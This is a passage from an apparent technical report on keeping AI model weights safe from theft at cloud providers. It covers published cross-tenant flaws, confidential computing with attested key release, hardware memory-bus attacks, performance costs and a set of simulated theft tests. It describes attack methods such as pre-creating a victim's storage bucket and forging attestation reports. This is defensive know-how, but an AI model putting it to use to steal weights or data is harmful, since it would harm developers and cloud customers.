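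Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably leaked in a crash report that the group took from an engineer's account. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a crash report, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. The board concluded that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the key was stolen, and that it was unresolved whether other keys had been lost.

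The board describes stolen email, and nothing in its report suggests that Storm-0558 reached weights or cloud storage. But anyone who can read an administrator's email can often reset that person's passwords, so accounts in a weight segment shouldn't have mailboxes or use email for recovery.

Much more recently, attackers also used a flaw in Azure API Management, a service customers use to run gateways in front of their own software. Kovacs (2026), in *Azure Flaw Exploited to Target Secrets at Norwegian Energy Firms*, reports that they went after secrets at companies including Equinor and Skagerak Energi. The flaw could expose secrets in instances that weren't properly secured, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes Azure API Management Classic Flaw as Actor Targets Customer Secrets* (2026). Customers' own settings therefore affected their exposure, whereas no setting would have stopped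 Actor tokens.

### Cases at AWS and Google Cloud

In August 2026 the security company Act found that Amazon Athena, a service for querying data in S3, let one customer read the text of other customers' queries. Athena runs on software that keeps a table of recent queries. AWS had blocked requests that named this table's catalogue in the query itself, but not requests that named it in a separate field. One response contained queries from 43 other identities, and some of the entries Act found were almost an hour old.

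Athena didn't reveal the results of those searches. But companies often use it to search their AWS logs, and a security team's queries might name the checkpoint, the roles that can read it and the servers under investigation. AWS blocked the request within two days of Act's report and finished the fix in every region two days later.

AWS's graph database, Neptune, had a potentially more serious flaw, which the vulnerability database GCVE lists as CVE-2026-110812, published in October 2026. An ordinary database user might have been able to run code through a feature for importing Gremlin data and reach internal service credentials. CosmosEscape also began with Gremlin, but it is unclear from the Neptune entry whether the credentials would have worked on other customers' databases.

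Some of the recent flaws were in managed AI platforms, where the provider runs the servers that hold the model. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two flaws in the developer software for AWS's AgentCore. They could have let attackers run commands in an AI agent's sandbox and reach AWS credentials, which would endanger the customer running the agent but not necessarily other customers.

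The case closest to a theft of weights comes from Google's Vertex AI. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines the software customers use to upload models. If a customer didn't specify a storage bucket, the software generated a bucket name from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed but not who owned it. Since bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, an attacker could create the bucket first and wait for the customer to upload a model into it.

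At that point the attacker already had a copy of the weights. Unit 42 also replaced the model with a file containing hostile code. The researchers' program swapped the file in about 1.4 seconds, less than the roughly 2.5 seconds Vertex AI took to collect the upload. When the customer deployed the model, the code ran on Google's servers and obtained a token. In Unit 42's test environment, that token gave read access to other models deployed in the same Google-run project, including one with its trained weights.

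The attack worked only if the customer relied on the default bucket name and didn't yet have that bucket in the region. Google fixed the software in two steps, on 31 March and 15 April 2026. A developer could have prevented the attack by specifying a bucket it owned. A service perimeter around the uploading machine should also have blocked the transfer to an outsider's bucket.

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe a similar naming flaw in another part of Vertex AI, disclosed in February 2026, and list model theft among its possible results. SC Media reports an earlier Vertex AI flaw, also found by Unit 42, in which deploying a malicious model could have let an attacker copy other models. Managed AI platforms need readable weights and often run files that customers supply, so they combine two risks that a weight segment is meant to keep apart. A developer with a valuable model should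 run its own inference servers and store checkpoints in a format that can't contain code.

### Smaller AI clouds

Developers also rent accelerators from "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in AI computing. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis ran on 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. The providers gave the testers access, and the testers looked for outdated software and wrong settings, using only already public flaws.

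At one provider, several customers shared the software that managed their containers, and much of the cluster's software was more than two years out of date. In one afternoon, testers built an attack that ran code in a second tenant, which they also controlled. At another provider, the customer's monitoring page contained a key that could read every customer's logs and measurements. Those customers included banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

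Two clusters had faults in the high-speed network between accelerators. Both had partition keys, but the provider had left active a default partition that covered other machines. With a standard diagnostic tool, the testers could see 532 names and endpoints on one network, some of them belonging to other customers. This didn't prove that the testers could read anyone's weights. With permission, a developer can run the same kind of check on its own cluster at any provider, and should see only its own machines.

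The testers also found that a customer could reach the network card's control interface from at least one server. These cards are small computers that often enforce the separation between customers. Erasing the server's disk doesn't erase the card, so one customer could leave altered software on it for the next.

The worst neoclouds were clearly easier to break into than the hyperscalers appear to be. An outsider needed a new flaw to get into other tenants through Entra ID or Vertex AI, while some neoclouds had left old flaws unpatched. But Nanos and colleagues don't give a failure rate for each test, so their results can't show how a typical neocloud compares with Azure. Azure passed several checks for outdated software, but its Nvidia driver was older than the recommended minimum in two of the environments tested. A neocloud that rents out whole machines and offers few shared services can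 have an advantage for a weight segment, because it has less shared software that could go wrong. According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier labs generally rent whole machines from neoclouds and give the operator only read access.

### What a count of published flaws leaves out

Azure has more of the serious cases described here than AWS or Google Cloud. Its customers might reasonably ask whether it is less secure, but the number of published flaws is a poor way to find out. Roughly,

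published flaws = existing flaws × share that researchers find × share that anyone publishes.

Suppose one provider has 40 serious flaws, researchers find half, and 80 percent of those become public, so the public learns of 16. Another provider has 80, researchers find a fifth, and 30 percent of those become public, so the public learns of about five. Judged by public flaws, the second provider looks about three times safer, even though it has twice as many flaws.

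Rewards affect how many flaws researchers find. Nanos and colleagues note that Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the best reports, while AWS pays much less. They knew of only one neocloud, Together, that ran a programme paying for reports. Researchers also return to products where they have found flaws before, as Gulbrandsrud did with API Connections, so one weak product can have a long list of reported flaws.

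The researchers who look for flaws have interests too. Google owns Wiz, for instance, though Google (2026) says Wiz will keep securing customers on every cloud. But ownership doesn't explain the whole pattern, since a Microsoft employee found the Automation flaw, and Mollema and Gulbrandsrud don't work for a rival cloud.

The CVE list is a particularly unreliable way to count cloud flaws. The Cyber Safety Review Board observed that cloud providers don't always register a flaw if customers have nothing to install. AWS followed this practice with Athena, so customers can learn little about flaws between tenants from GCVE's list of 322 AWS vulnerabilities. Google registered the Vertex AI flaw from February 2026 even though customers didn't have to act. According to The Hacker News (2026), it had not registered the one Unit 42 found, although customers did need to update their software. A broader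 collection by senyuuri, in *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, draws on 275 flaws but is also limited to disclosed ones.

The board's comparison of the providers is better evidence because the board looked at their practices directly. It interviewed several large cloud companies and found that others had protections for signing keys and tokens that Microsoft lacked in 2023. Together with the Actor token flaw two years later, this is good evidence that Microsoft's identity systems lagged behind its competitors'. It doesn't show that Azure is the least secure of the three today, or that S3 and Google Cloud Storage have no equivalent of the Cosmos Master Key. A developer on Azure should be especially reluctant to rely on Entra ID alone, and a developer on AWS or Google Cloud should still encrypt checkpoints before upload.

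### When nobody finds evidence of misuse

Providers usually announce a repaired flaw with a statement that they found no sign of abuse. How reassuring this is depends on whether abuse would have left a sign. If *p* is the chance, before anyone looks, that someone abused the flaw, and *d* is the chance that the search would have found it, then

chance of abuse after finding nothing = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

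Suppose the chance was 10 percent before the search. If the search would catch nine cases in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1 percent. The chance is still about 8 percent if the search would catch only one case in five, so customers learn almost nothing from the announcement.

Microsoft's internal records showed no abuse of Actor tokens, but whether customers can check for themselves depends on what an intruder did. Reading a customer's directory left no record that the customer could see. To steal a checkpoint, an intruder would also have had to create or alter an account in the directory, which usually left an audit log entry. That entry paired the administrator's sign-in name with the display name of a Microsoft service, such as "Office 365 Exchange Online". Mollema published a search for such entries, so a developer that kept its Entra audit logs from before July 2025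 can look for signs that someone used this route to its weights. A developer that deleted those logs has to rely on Microsoft's finding.

Storm-0558 had been reading mail for about a month before anyone noticed, and Microsoft learned of it from a customer, the State Department. The board also heard that the intrusion may have begun before the published date, since Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days and earlier activity could have gone unrecorded by the time anyone looked. If the State Department had not bought the premium log, Microsoft might have continued to say, truthfully, that it had no evidence of misuse.

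When a provider discloses a flaw, it should say which logs it searched, how far back they went, and whether they would have recorded an attack. A developer can ask for these details after each disclosure, and should keep its own sign-in, storage and key logs for at least a year, preferably for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

### Causes that recur

Many of these flaws have similar causes, even though they occurred in different products.

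| Cause | Where it occurred | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A shared service uses its own broad rights to carry out a stranger's request | API Connections, CosmosEscape | Turn off shared services the segment doesn't need |
| One part of a service checks a request and another interprets it differently | Athena, Azure Automation, API Connections | Use private networking where it applies |
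| Old keys or interfaces keep working | Storm-0558's signing key, Actor tokens | Ask when the provider will retire them |
| Software takes a matching name as proof of ownership | Both Vertex AI naming flaws of 2026 | Name the segment's own buckets and block uploads to any others |
| Customers' code runs near the provider's credentials | ChaosDB, possibly Neptune | Rent whole machines and avoid managed platforms that run other customers' code |

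Security engineers call the problem in the first row a "confused deputy". Vectra AI's *Azure’s Hidden Operators* uses API Connections as its main example and explains that when a deputy serves many organisations, the damage can spread between them. NetSPI had earlier found a cross-tenant flaw in Microsoft's Power Platform Connectors, which also link customers' services. These products are useful because they hold credentials for many systems, but this also means that a mistake in one product can expose a lot.

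AI is probably making these mistakes easier to find. Unit 42 used a language model to search Google's code for places where a customer's project details determined the name of a cloud resource, and says analysis that once took days is now much faster. Attackers can do the same with any code they can get. Gulbrandsrud extracted some of Microsoft's code from a machine that Azure rents to customers.

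Providers can search their code this way too, but a quick repair may leave the underlying cause in place. Microsoft's first fix for API Connections blocked one path to an over-privileged service, and Gulbrandsrud soon found others. For CosmosEscape, Microsoft took longer but replaced the key itself. After a cross-tenant flaw, a developer should ask whether the provider has removed the broad credential or only blocked the known way of reaching it. If the credential remains, the developer should keep any extra precautions until it is removed.

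## Keeping the provider out of memory: confidential computing

Encrypting the checkpoint before upload hides it from the storage service, but the inference server has to decrypt it, which exposes it to the hypervisor underneath. Computing directly on encrypted numbers would solve this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) rules it out as still impractical at the scale of AI inference. The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets. The processor also signs evidence of what the machine is running, which the developer can check before sending any secrets.

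### What each technology protects

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX each protect a whole virtual machine. The memory chips hold the machine's data as ciphertext, and the processor decrypts it only for that machine. The processor controls which machine may use each page of memory, so the hypervisor can't simply swap pages or map them into another machine. The hypervisor still starts and stops the protected machine.

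Neither covers the accelerators, where the weights are held most of the time. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The GPU stops the host from reading its memory, disables debugging tools and encrypts its traffic with the protected virtual machine. It can also encrypt traffic between GPUs in the same server. It doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the weights stay there unencrypted, behind access controls, because the GPU reads them constantly and decrypting them each time would be too slow.

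An AWS Nitro Enclave is a small virtual machine split off from an ordinary one, with no network connection and only one channel to its parent. This isolation keeps the weights from the customer's own administrators, who control the parent. But AWS's hypervisor enforces the isolation and signs the attestation evidence, so the customer still relies on AWS to restrict its own operators.

| Technology | What it removes from the trusted computing base | What the developer still trusts |
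|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, host administrators, other tenants | AMD's processor and its firmware, and all software in the virtual machine |
| Intel TDX | The same | Intel's processor and its firmware, and all software in the virtual machine |
| NVIDIA confidential mode | The host's access to GPU memory and links | NVIDIA's GPU and firmware, and the processor's protection |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The parent machine and its administrators | AWS's hypervisor, hardware and signing keys |

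A developer that combines TDX with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure depends less on Microsoft and more on Intel and NVIDIA. This is usually a good trade, because the chip makers don't run the server, and a thief at Intel would still need access to a machine at Microsoft. Microsoft could still switch the server off, so NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assumes the operator can be trusted to keep the server available, but not with model keys or readable weights.

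### Releasing the keys to a proven machine

Suppose the developer has encrypted the checkpoint's 500 shards and keeps the root key in a key manager outside the provider's cloud. In attested key release, the key manager unwraps the data keys only for a server that can prove what it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline the exchange, and Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, give details for Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Put together, it works like this:

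1. The processor measures the virtual machine's firmware and software as it starts. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The developer recorded the expected hash when it built the approved image.
2. The server creates a temporary key pair and requests a signed report from the processor. The report contains the measurements, the firmware version, the temporary public key and a random number from the key manager, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
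3. Each GPU signs a report of its own firmware and settings, with a key that traces back to an identity built into the chip.
4. The key manager checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates, makes sure nobody has revoked them, and compares the measurements with its approved list.
5. The key manager unwraps the 500 data keys, encrypts them with the temporary public key and sends them. The provider's network carries the message but can't open it.
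6. The server downloads the encrypted shards, decrypts them in protected memory and passes the weights to the GPUs over the encrypted link.

Attestation stops a thief from getting the 500 data keys with only an inference server's credentials, because the thief also needs a report from a machine running the approved image. Without attestation, the thief's request would look like an ordinary restart in the key log.

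### Who checks the evidence

If the provider runs the verifier, the developer still has to trust the provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud company has physical and network access to its own key service and could bypass the policy that requires a valid report. An administrator of the developer's own cloud account could also remove the requirement by editing the key policy.

A verifier outside the provider's cloud avoids this, but somebody has to maintain it. In October 2025 a firmware update changed the format of SEV-SNP reports on Google's machines, and Google Cloud's *Release notes* warned that software written for the old format might fail. A developer whose verifier failed could not have started new inference servers until someone fixed it. Testing the verifier regularly against a spare machine is worthwhile, as is having a second person who can repair it.

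### What the approved code can do

A valid attestation report shows which program is running but not whether the program is safe. An approved image that writes crash dumps to outside storage will pass every check and may still leak the weights. NVIDIA lists vulnerable inference code and malicious images among the things that confidential computing doesn't protect against.

Remote management tools are a more ordinary danger. Many companies run their servers with Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises containers. Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine with root privileges. If the provider runs Kubernetes for the customer, that administrator may work for the provider. Schambach and colleagues propose attesting the inference program itself, releasing keys only to that program, and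 disabling memory dumps. A weight segment could go further by using an image that doesn't support remote sessions.

The developer also has to know that the approved image matches the source code its engineers reviewed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which two parties compile the same code separately and compare the results. An intruder would then have to compromise both build systems in the same way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest a generic loader, with nothing in it specific to any particular model, so that the image rarely needs to change.

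Two programs that are each harmless alone, one allowed to load weights and the other to export results, might together copy the checkpoint. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), current accelerators can't prevent this. A segment therefore still needs its limit on outgoing data, enforced by a gateway that the inference server can't reconfigure.

### Why the key manager must refuse old firmware

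In February 2025, Google Cloud announced a flaw in AMD processors that let someone with root access to the physical host break into SEV-SNP machines. Google had already installed the fix. It also published the lowest safe versions, including SEV-SNP firmware version 24 and microcode version 219, which customers could compare with their attestation reports.

The key manager should make this comparison automatically. Otherwise a dishonest operator could keep one server on the old firmware, start the approved image there and use the known flaw to read its memory. AMD ties its signing keys to firmware versions, so old firmware can't normally sign a report as if it were new. The key manager must also reject versions of the developer's own software that have serious bugs. If version 3 of the inference image has such a bug and is still accepted, a thief can start it deliberately. Pattern Labs and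 Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack.

The drawback of raising the minimum version is that servers the provider hasn't updated can't get keys. Raising it also doesn't affect servers that already hold the weights, so after a serious flaw is found, the developer has to restart them on updated hosts, a few at a time to keep the service running.

### What it costs in speed

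*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports paired tests on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Each pair used the same disks, model and GPUs, with the confidential settings on in one test and off in the other.

| Workload | Loss of speed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, adapted software | Under 1% | Very little cost left |
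| One GPU, standard software | 34–39% | The GPU waits while each token is copied out |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | 1.5% | Encrypted traffic between GPUs |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% | More of that traffic |
| Eight GPUs, short answers of 256 tokens | 14% | Encrypted traffic while the model reads the prompt |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | Steps take 11–13% longer | Encrypted traffic between GPUs |

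The GPUs' arithmetic hardly slowed at all. Most of the cost came from communication. Every time the processor gave a GPU a task, the encrypted command channel added about 12 microseconds. In one test, producing the next token for eight users took about 185 such tasks, which adds up to

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

That is close to the measured increase, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds per step, which cut throughput by a third. Developers can avoid most of this increase by recording the whole step as a single "CUDA graph" that the GPU replays without further instructions. They also need a patch that copies finished tokens out in the background, as the software does when confidential mode is off. Asad and Grunseid wrote that the patch was not yet standard in the common serving programs.

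Encrypting the links between GPUs took 10 to 18 percent of their bandwidth. Software can't remove this loss, but a developer can reduce it by splitting each layer of the model across fewer GPUs. Using four instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94 percent of the throughput.

For a fleet that needs 64 inference servers, a 3 percent loss of throughput means renting two more. A 35 percent loss means renting 35 more, so a company that tested an untuned system could easily give up on confidential computing. On an older H200 GPU, Schambach and colleagues measured throughput losses of 63 percent with one request at a time and 35 percent with 64 at a time. Their model had only 8 billion parameters, and each step is short in a small model, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

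Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that probably benefits from a low figure. Still, they published their bad results beside the good ones, and repeated the main eight-GPU test five times with each setting in two separate sessions. They assumed the security holds, which is the larger gap in their evidence. They also didn't measure how long attestation or starting a protected machine takes.

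### Models that need more than one server

Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the 2-terabyte example checkpoint needs at least 11, more than one eight-GPU server holds. The 8-bit version, at 1 terabyte, fits on eight and leaves some memory for users' conversations. Each GPU would receive 125 gigabytes over an encrypted link that carried about 10 gigabytes per second in one of Asad and Grunseid's tests and 3.5 in another. Loading would take between 12 and 36 seconds, less than the 80 seconds needed to download the file at 100 gigabits per second.

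Confidential mode is much more restrictive between servers. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs and network cards, so the data has to go through the processor on each server. If that path also carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, it would use a fifth of a 400-gigabit network port. They didn't test training across servers, so their 10 to 13 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for a large cluster.

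A new standard called TDISP should eventually let a protected virtual machine use GPUs and network cards directly, with encrypted transfers, but it wasn't available on the tested system. Until it is, a developer training across many Blackwell servers probably has to either accept a large slowdown or leave the weights where the provider could read them in memory, and most will do the latter.

The choice of rented machines can be even narrower. Google Cloud's release notes up to September 2026 list two confidential machine types with GPUs, one with a single H100 and the other with a single RTX PRO 6000. Neither could hold even the four-bit, 500-gigabyte version of the example model. A developer should ask any provider whether it supports confidential mode on a complete eight-GPU server, and test that setup before designing a segment around it.

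### When the chip's maker is also the host

The release notes list no confidential machine with a TPU, Google's own accelerator. Trainium, Amazon's accelerator, raises the same difficulty. Even if Google or Amazon gave its chip every feature that NVIDIA's has, the same company would still design the chip, write its firmware, sign its attestation reports and run the data center.

Attestation could still protect against one dishonest employee there if different teams controlled the signing keys and the servers. It couldn't protect against a decision by the whole company or a government order to produce a false report. Outside experts could reduce the problem by inspecting the hardware design and checking that the published firmware matches what the chips run.

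A developer could also attach an unprotected accelerator to a protected virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement "is not airtight", because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. A developer using TPUs or Trainium should therefore assume that the provider could read the weights unless the provider supplies good evidence that it can't.

### Attacks by the host's own software

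Confidential machines regularly turn out to have flaws that only someone in control of the host could exploit. Google Cloud published seven bulletins about such flaws between February 2024 and August 2026. The latest covered TDX firmware, which might have let a dishonest host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google said it had already updated its servers, but a customer who wants protection from Google needs attestation reports to confirm that.

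Two attacks published in 2026 broke SEV-SNP's memory protections. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) misdirected traffic inside the processor so that its security co-processor set up the protections incorrectly. The attackers could then read and change a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) gained the same access to memory in a machine that had fully passed attestation.

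A third attack, *Mior* (2026), is especially serious for key release. As an AMD server starts, the co-processor fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich redirected some of these writes to a graphics card, which left part of the real table blank. The hypervisor could then change the table, turn on debugging for a protected machine and read its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers also copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so that its signed reports described the harmless image. If someone did this to a weight segment, the key manager would receive a correctly signed report with the expected measurement and send the data keys to the attacker.

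The attacker has to control the hypervisor, the server's start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card. An ordinary intruder in the customer's account controls none of these, but the provider controls all three. AMD dated its SEV firmware fix 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December. A developer using SEV-SNP needs to find out which of these updates its provider has installed and raise the minimum version in the key manager to match.

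These attacks matter even though the weights are mostly in GPU memory. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory isolation depends on the processor's protected environment, not on the GPU alone. The protected virtual machine sends the GPU its commands, so someone who takes over that machine can use them to copy the weights out of GPU memory.

### The AMD flaws that Google reported in November

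In November 2026 Google warned customers about three flaws in AMD's Turin processors that might let one program infer another's data from tiny timing differences. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) lists the affected machine series, which include C4D and G4. Google's release notes show that it also offers both series as confidential machines, so the warning is relevant to confidential computing.

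However, the remaining danger is inside a single virtual machine, because Google had already put protections in place between virtual machines and between them and the host. If a segment's inference server runs only approved code, an attack from another program on the same virtual machine is unlikely. The server still needs the operating system's patch, followed by a full stop and start. The patch changes the image's measurement, so the developer has to approve the new measurement before the restart, or the server won't get its keys.

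The confidential C4D and G4 machines have a more basic weakness because they use SEV, AMD's older technology, which encrypts memory but lacks SEV-SNP's protection against a hypervisor that tampers with pages. SEV is therefore not equivalent to SEV-SNP for a developer worried about Google's staff.

*SKYFALL*, published the same week, extends this family of timing flaws across the boundary between host and protected machine. A hypervisor makes an SEV-SNP machine fail to start, then reads fragments of its saved state that the processor left behind. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way from a test machine they had changed to pause while the key was exposed. They said a real attacker could reach the same moment by running the machine one step at a time.

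Leaks like this are too slow to be a practical way to copy 2 terabytes, but the example's 500 data keys total only 16 kilobytes, and the provider already stores the ciphertext. The inference server should therefore erase each data key as soon as it has decrypted the shard. A thief then has only a few minutes at start-up to steal the keys, instead of the weeks that a server may run.

Chip makers don't promise to prevent every leak of this kind. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* summarises research in which a host traced the memory access patterns of Intel TDX machines. AMD considers such techniques known and outside what SEV-SNP is designed to stop. AMD's *SNPeek* says the same about a toolkit for its own processors. AMD advises programmers to use algorithms whose timing doesn't depend on secret data, which is practical for the code that handles keys, where it also matters most.

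### A $200 board on the memory bus

The provider can also open the server. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack in which they attached a device to the wires between a processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. They analysed the ciphertext to extract the keys that Intel processors use for attestation, from machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With those keys, they could run GPU work without any protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation.

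A stolen attestation key works away from the machine it came from, so a thief could buy a server, extract its key in private, and pose as a protected machine to the developer's key manager. To prevent this, the key manager should accept attestation reports only from the particular processors the developer rents. AMD's reports can include the chip's identity, and Intel's certificates identify the platform. Keeping a list for 64 servers is manageable if the provider tells the developer whenever it replaces one. The list doesn't protect against the provider itself, which has physical access to the listed machines.

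Unlike TEE.fail, which only observed memory traffic, DDRop, announced in September 2026, changes what the processor reads. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that an attacker inserts a small circuit board, which costs under $200 to build, between the processor and a memory module. The board drops chosen writes, leaving the old data in place. That data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date, because checking this for a cloud server's large memory would add too much overhead.

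On TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to read a protected machine's memory and switch on debugging. They also replaced a machine's launch measurement, so that a hostile machine could pass as a trusted one. They showed the memory read and the debugging switch only in TDX's default mode. Intel also has an optional, stricter mode, and a developer can ask which one the provider uses.

DDRop requires control of the server's software as well as brief physical access. At a hyperscaler, the technicians who replace memory modules usually aren't the engineers who maintain the hypervisor, so an employee would probably need an accomplice. The provider, acting deliberately or under a government's orders, could assign one person from each team to the attack.

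The developer can't expect a patch for a physical attack. AMD responded to an earlier one in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* by saying that it planned no fix, because SEV-SNP isn't designed to resist such attacks. AMD does sometimes issue a fix anyway. The flaw described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* needed physical access but still received new firmware in December 2025. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks from its threat model. Its GPUs' memory is harder to tap than ordinary memory modules because it sits in the same package as the chip, but anyone who tapped it would find the weights unencrypted.

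### How the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design holds up

Pattern Labs and Anthropic published their design in June 2025, four months before TEE.fail. They did list side channels, physical access and hardware flaws among the risks that every such system inherits. For these risks, they mainly advised watching for new vulnerabilities and installing patches promptly, which doesn't help when the manufacturer plans no patch.

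Under one industry definition, confidential computing aims to make theft by a machine's operator not "economically or logically viable". By that test, the design does well against a curious engineer with access to the hypervisor, who would need a new flaw or a badly outdated server. It does much worse against a patient attacker inside the data centre. The $200 price of a board is trivial compared with the tens of millions of dollars spent training a model, so the attacker's main obstacles are the expertise required and the risk of getting caught.

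The hardest choice in the design is where to put the key manager. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three locations: the provider's own key service, a separate machine that the developer controls, and the protected environment itself. They read RAND's recommendations for its two highest security levels as requiring the protected environment, because the key then never leaves protected memory. This is sensible protection against the developer's own staff, but it also puts the root key in the provider's building, in the kind of memory that Mior and DDRop can read.

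For a developer mainly worried about the provider, a separate key manager now looks safer. It can reject old firmware, check each processor against its list and limit how often it releases keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key manager offline except when a server needs to load weights. In the earlier evaluation example, it would be online only from the approval at 09:20 until 10:00, so a forged report sent at midnight would get no answer. A thief would have to get past both the approval and the attestation, by sending a convincing report from the right processor during those 40 minutes.

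The design covers only inference, treats each accelerator as a single device, and excludes the connections between accelerators. The full 2-terabyte checkpoint would need two servers, so it falls partly outside that scope, but the 8-bit version on one eight-GPU server fits the design well. For that version, with tuned software, the protection reduces throughput by a few percent and is worth having even though a determined provider could defeat it.

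## Judging whether a finished segment is good enough

Before putting real weights into a finished segment, the developer should try to steal something from it. The developer can test its own settings this way in a few days, but it can't test the provider's staff or internal software. For those, it has to rely on auditors, contracts and a plan for when something goes wrong.

### Ten attempted thefts

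The testers should try to steal a fake checkpoint, made of 500 shards of random numbers that total 2 terabytes, encrypted and stored exactly as the real one will be. They also need an account at the same provider with no link to the company, so they can attempt the theft as an outsider.

| Attempt | What should happen | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| From an inference server, upload a shard to the thief's storage with the thief's credentials | The private endpoint refuses | An intruder on the server can copy out the checkpoint without using any of the developer's permissions |
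| Download a shard over the internet with a server's valid credentials | The storage service refuses | Stolen credentials are enough, and the private network adds nothing |
| As the segment's administrator, share a disk snapshot with the thief's account | The policy set above the account refuses | One stolen login can give away the weights |
| Request data keys from a machine with an unapproved image, then from one with old firmware | The key manager refuses both | The encryption is only as safe as the server's credentials |
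| Request read access and approve the request with the same login | The approval system refuses | One person can do the whole job |
| Read a shard a minute after the permission lapses | The storage service refuses | Temporary access is really permanent |
| From a server, look up a made-up name in a domain the testers own | No query reaches the testers' name server | Data can leak through name lookups |
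| Push random data through the gateway for a day | The gateway stops at the daily quota and an alarm goes off | The limit on outgoing data doesn't work |
| As the segment's administrator, delete an hour of logs | The log account refuses and alerts someone | A thief can erase the evidence |
| From a similar machine in another account, contact the training cluster | Nothing answers | Weights could leave over the fast network, bypassing the gateway |

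A refusal isn't enough to pass a test, because a request can also fail for an unrelated reason, such as a mistyped bucket name. The testers should first run each attempt somewhere it ought to work. For the upload, they can send a shard to the thief's storage from an ordinary machine outside the segment, and if that fails, the test is broken.

The testers should also find out which control refused the request. For the third of its five security levels, RAND recommends two independent layers of protection, each able to hold if the other fails, and treats the failure of either as a failure of the whole system. In a spare copy of the segment, the testers can switch off the endpoint policy and repeat the upload. On AWS the upload will probably succeed, because no other rule covers that request. If it does, the developer knows that only one layer blocks the upload and should watch that policy closely.

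Real weights should stay out of the segment if the upload, download or snapshot test fails, because the whole checkpoint could leak through any of those routes within minutes or hours.

The developer can script most of these attempts and repeat them after every change, because one new endpoint or exception can make a segment that passed earlier fail. At higher levels, RAND also recommends running software inside the segment that constantly tries to copy itself and contact an outside address. People should also attack the segment, starting from a server that holds the weights and looking for exits that nobody thought to list.

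### What rests on the provider's audits

A segment could pass all ten tests and still be exposed to an undiscovered flaw like CosmosEscape. The tests check how the provider's software handles requests that arrive in the normal way. They don't cover who can log in to the hosts, whether old signing keys still work, or what happens to a server's firmware between customers. Providers mostly answer those questions with audit reports.

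A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion of a company's controls. The company describes its system and controls, and the accountants judge them against general criteria for security and, if the company chooses, other subjects such as confidentiality and availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is the one to ask for because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

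FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing and monitoring cloud services that federal agencies use. It sets minimum controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so a provider has less freedom to choose what an assessor checks. FedRAMP High is for the most sensitive unclassified data.

| Question about the provider | SOC 2 Type 2 | FedRAMP High |
|---|---|---|
| Does it review staff access and remove people who leave? | Usually, from samples | Yes, from samples |
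| Has anyone tried to break in? | Only if the provider counts such tests among its controls | Yes, within an agreed scope |
| Could an unknown flaw let one tenant reach another? | No | Only if the testers happen to find one |
| Could senior managers order a copy of the weights? | No | No |
| Do the controls suit checkpoints and accelerator networks? | Not specifically | Not specifically |

Sampling can easily miss rare abuses. Suppose 1 percent of a provider's approvals for staff access are improper, and the auditors examine 25. The chance that they see even one improper approval is

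1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22 percent.

Microsoft had SOC 2 reports and a FedRAMP High authorisation for Azure when Wiz found each of the Cosmos DB flaws. The audits may still have been careful, because auditors check whether a company does what it has committed to do, and nobody had listed a key that opened every customer's database among the things to check for.

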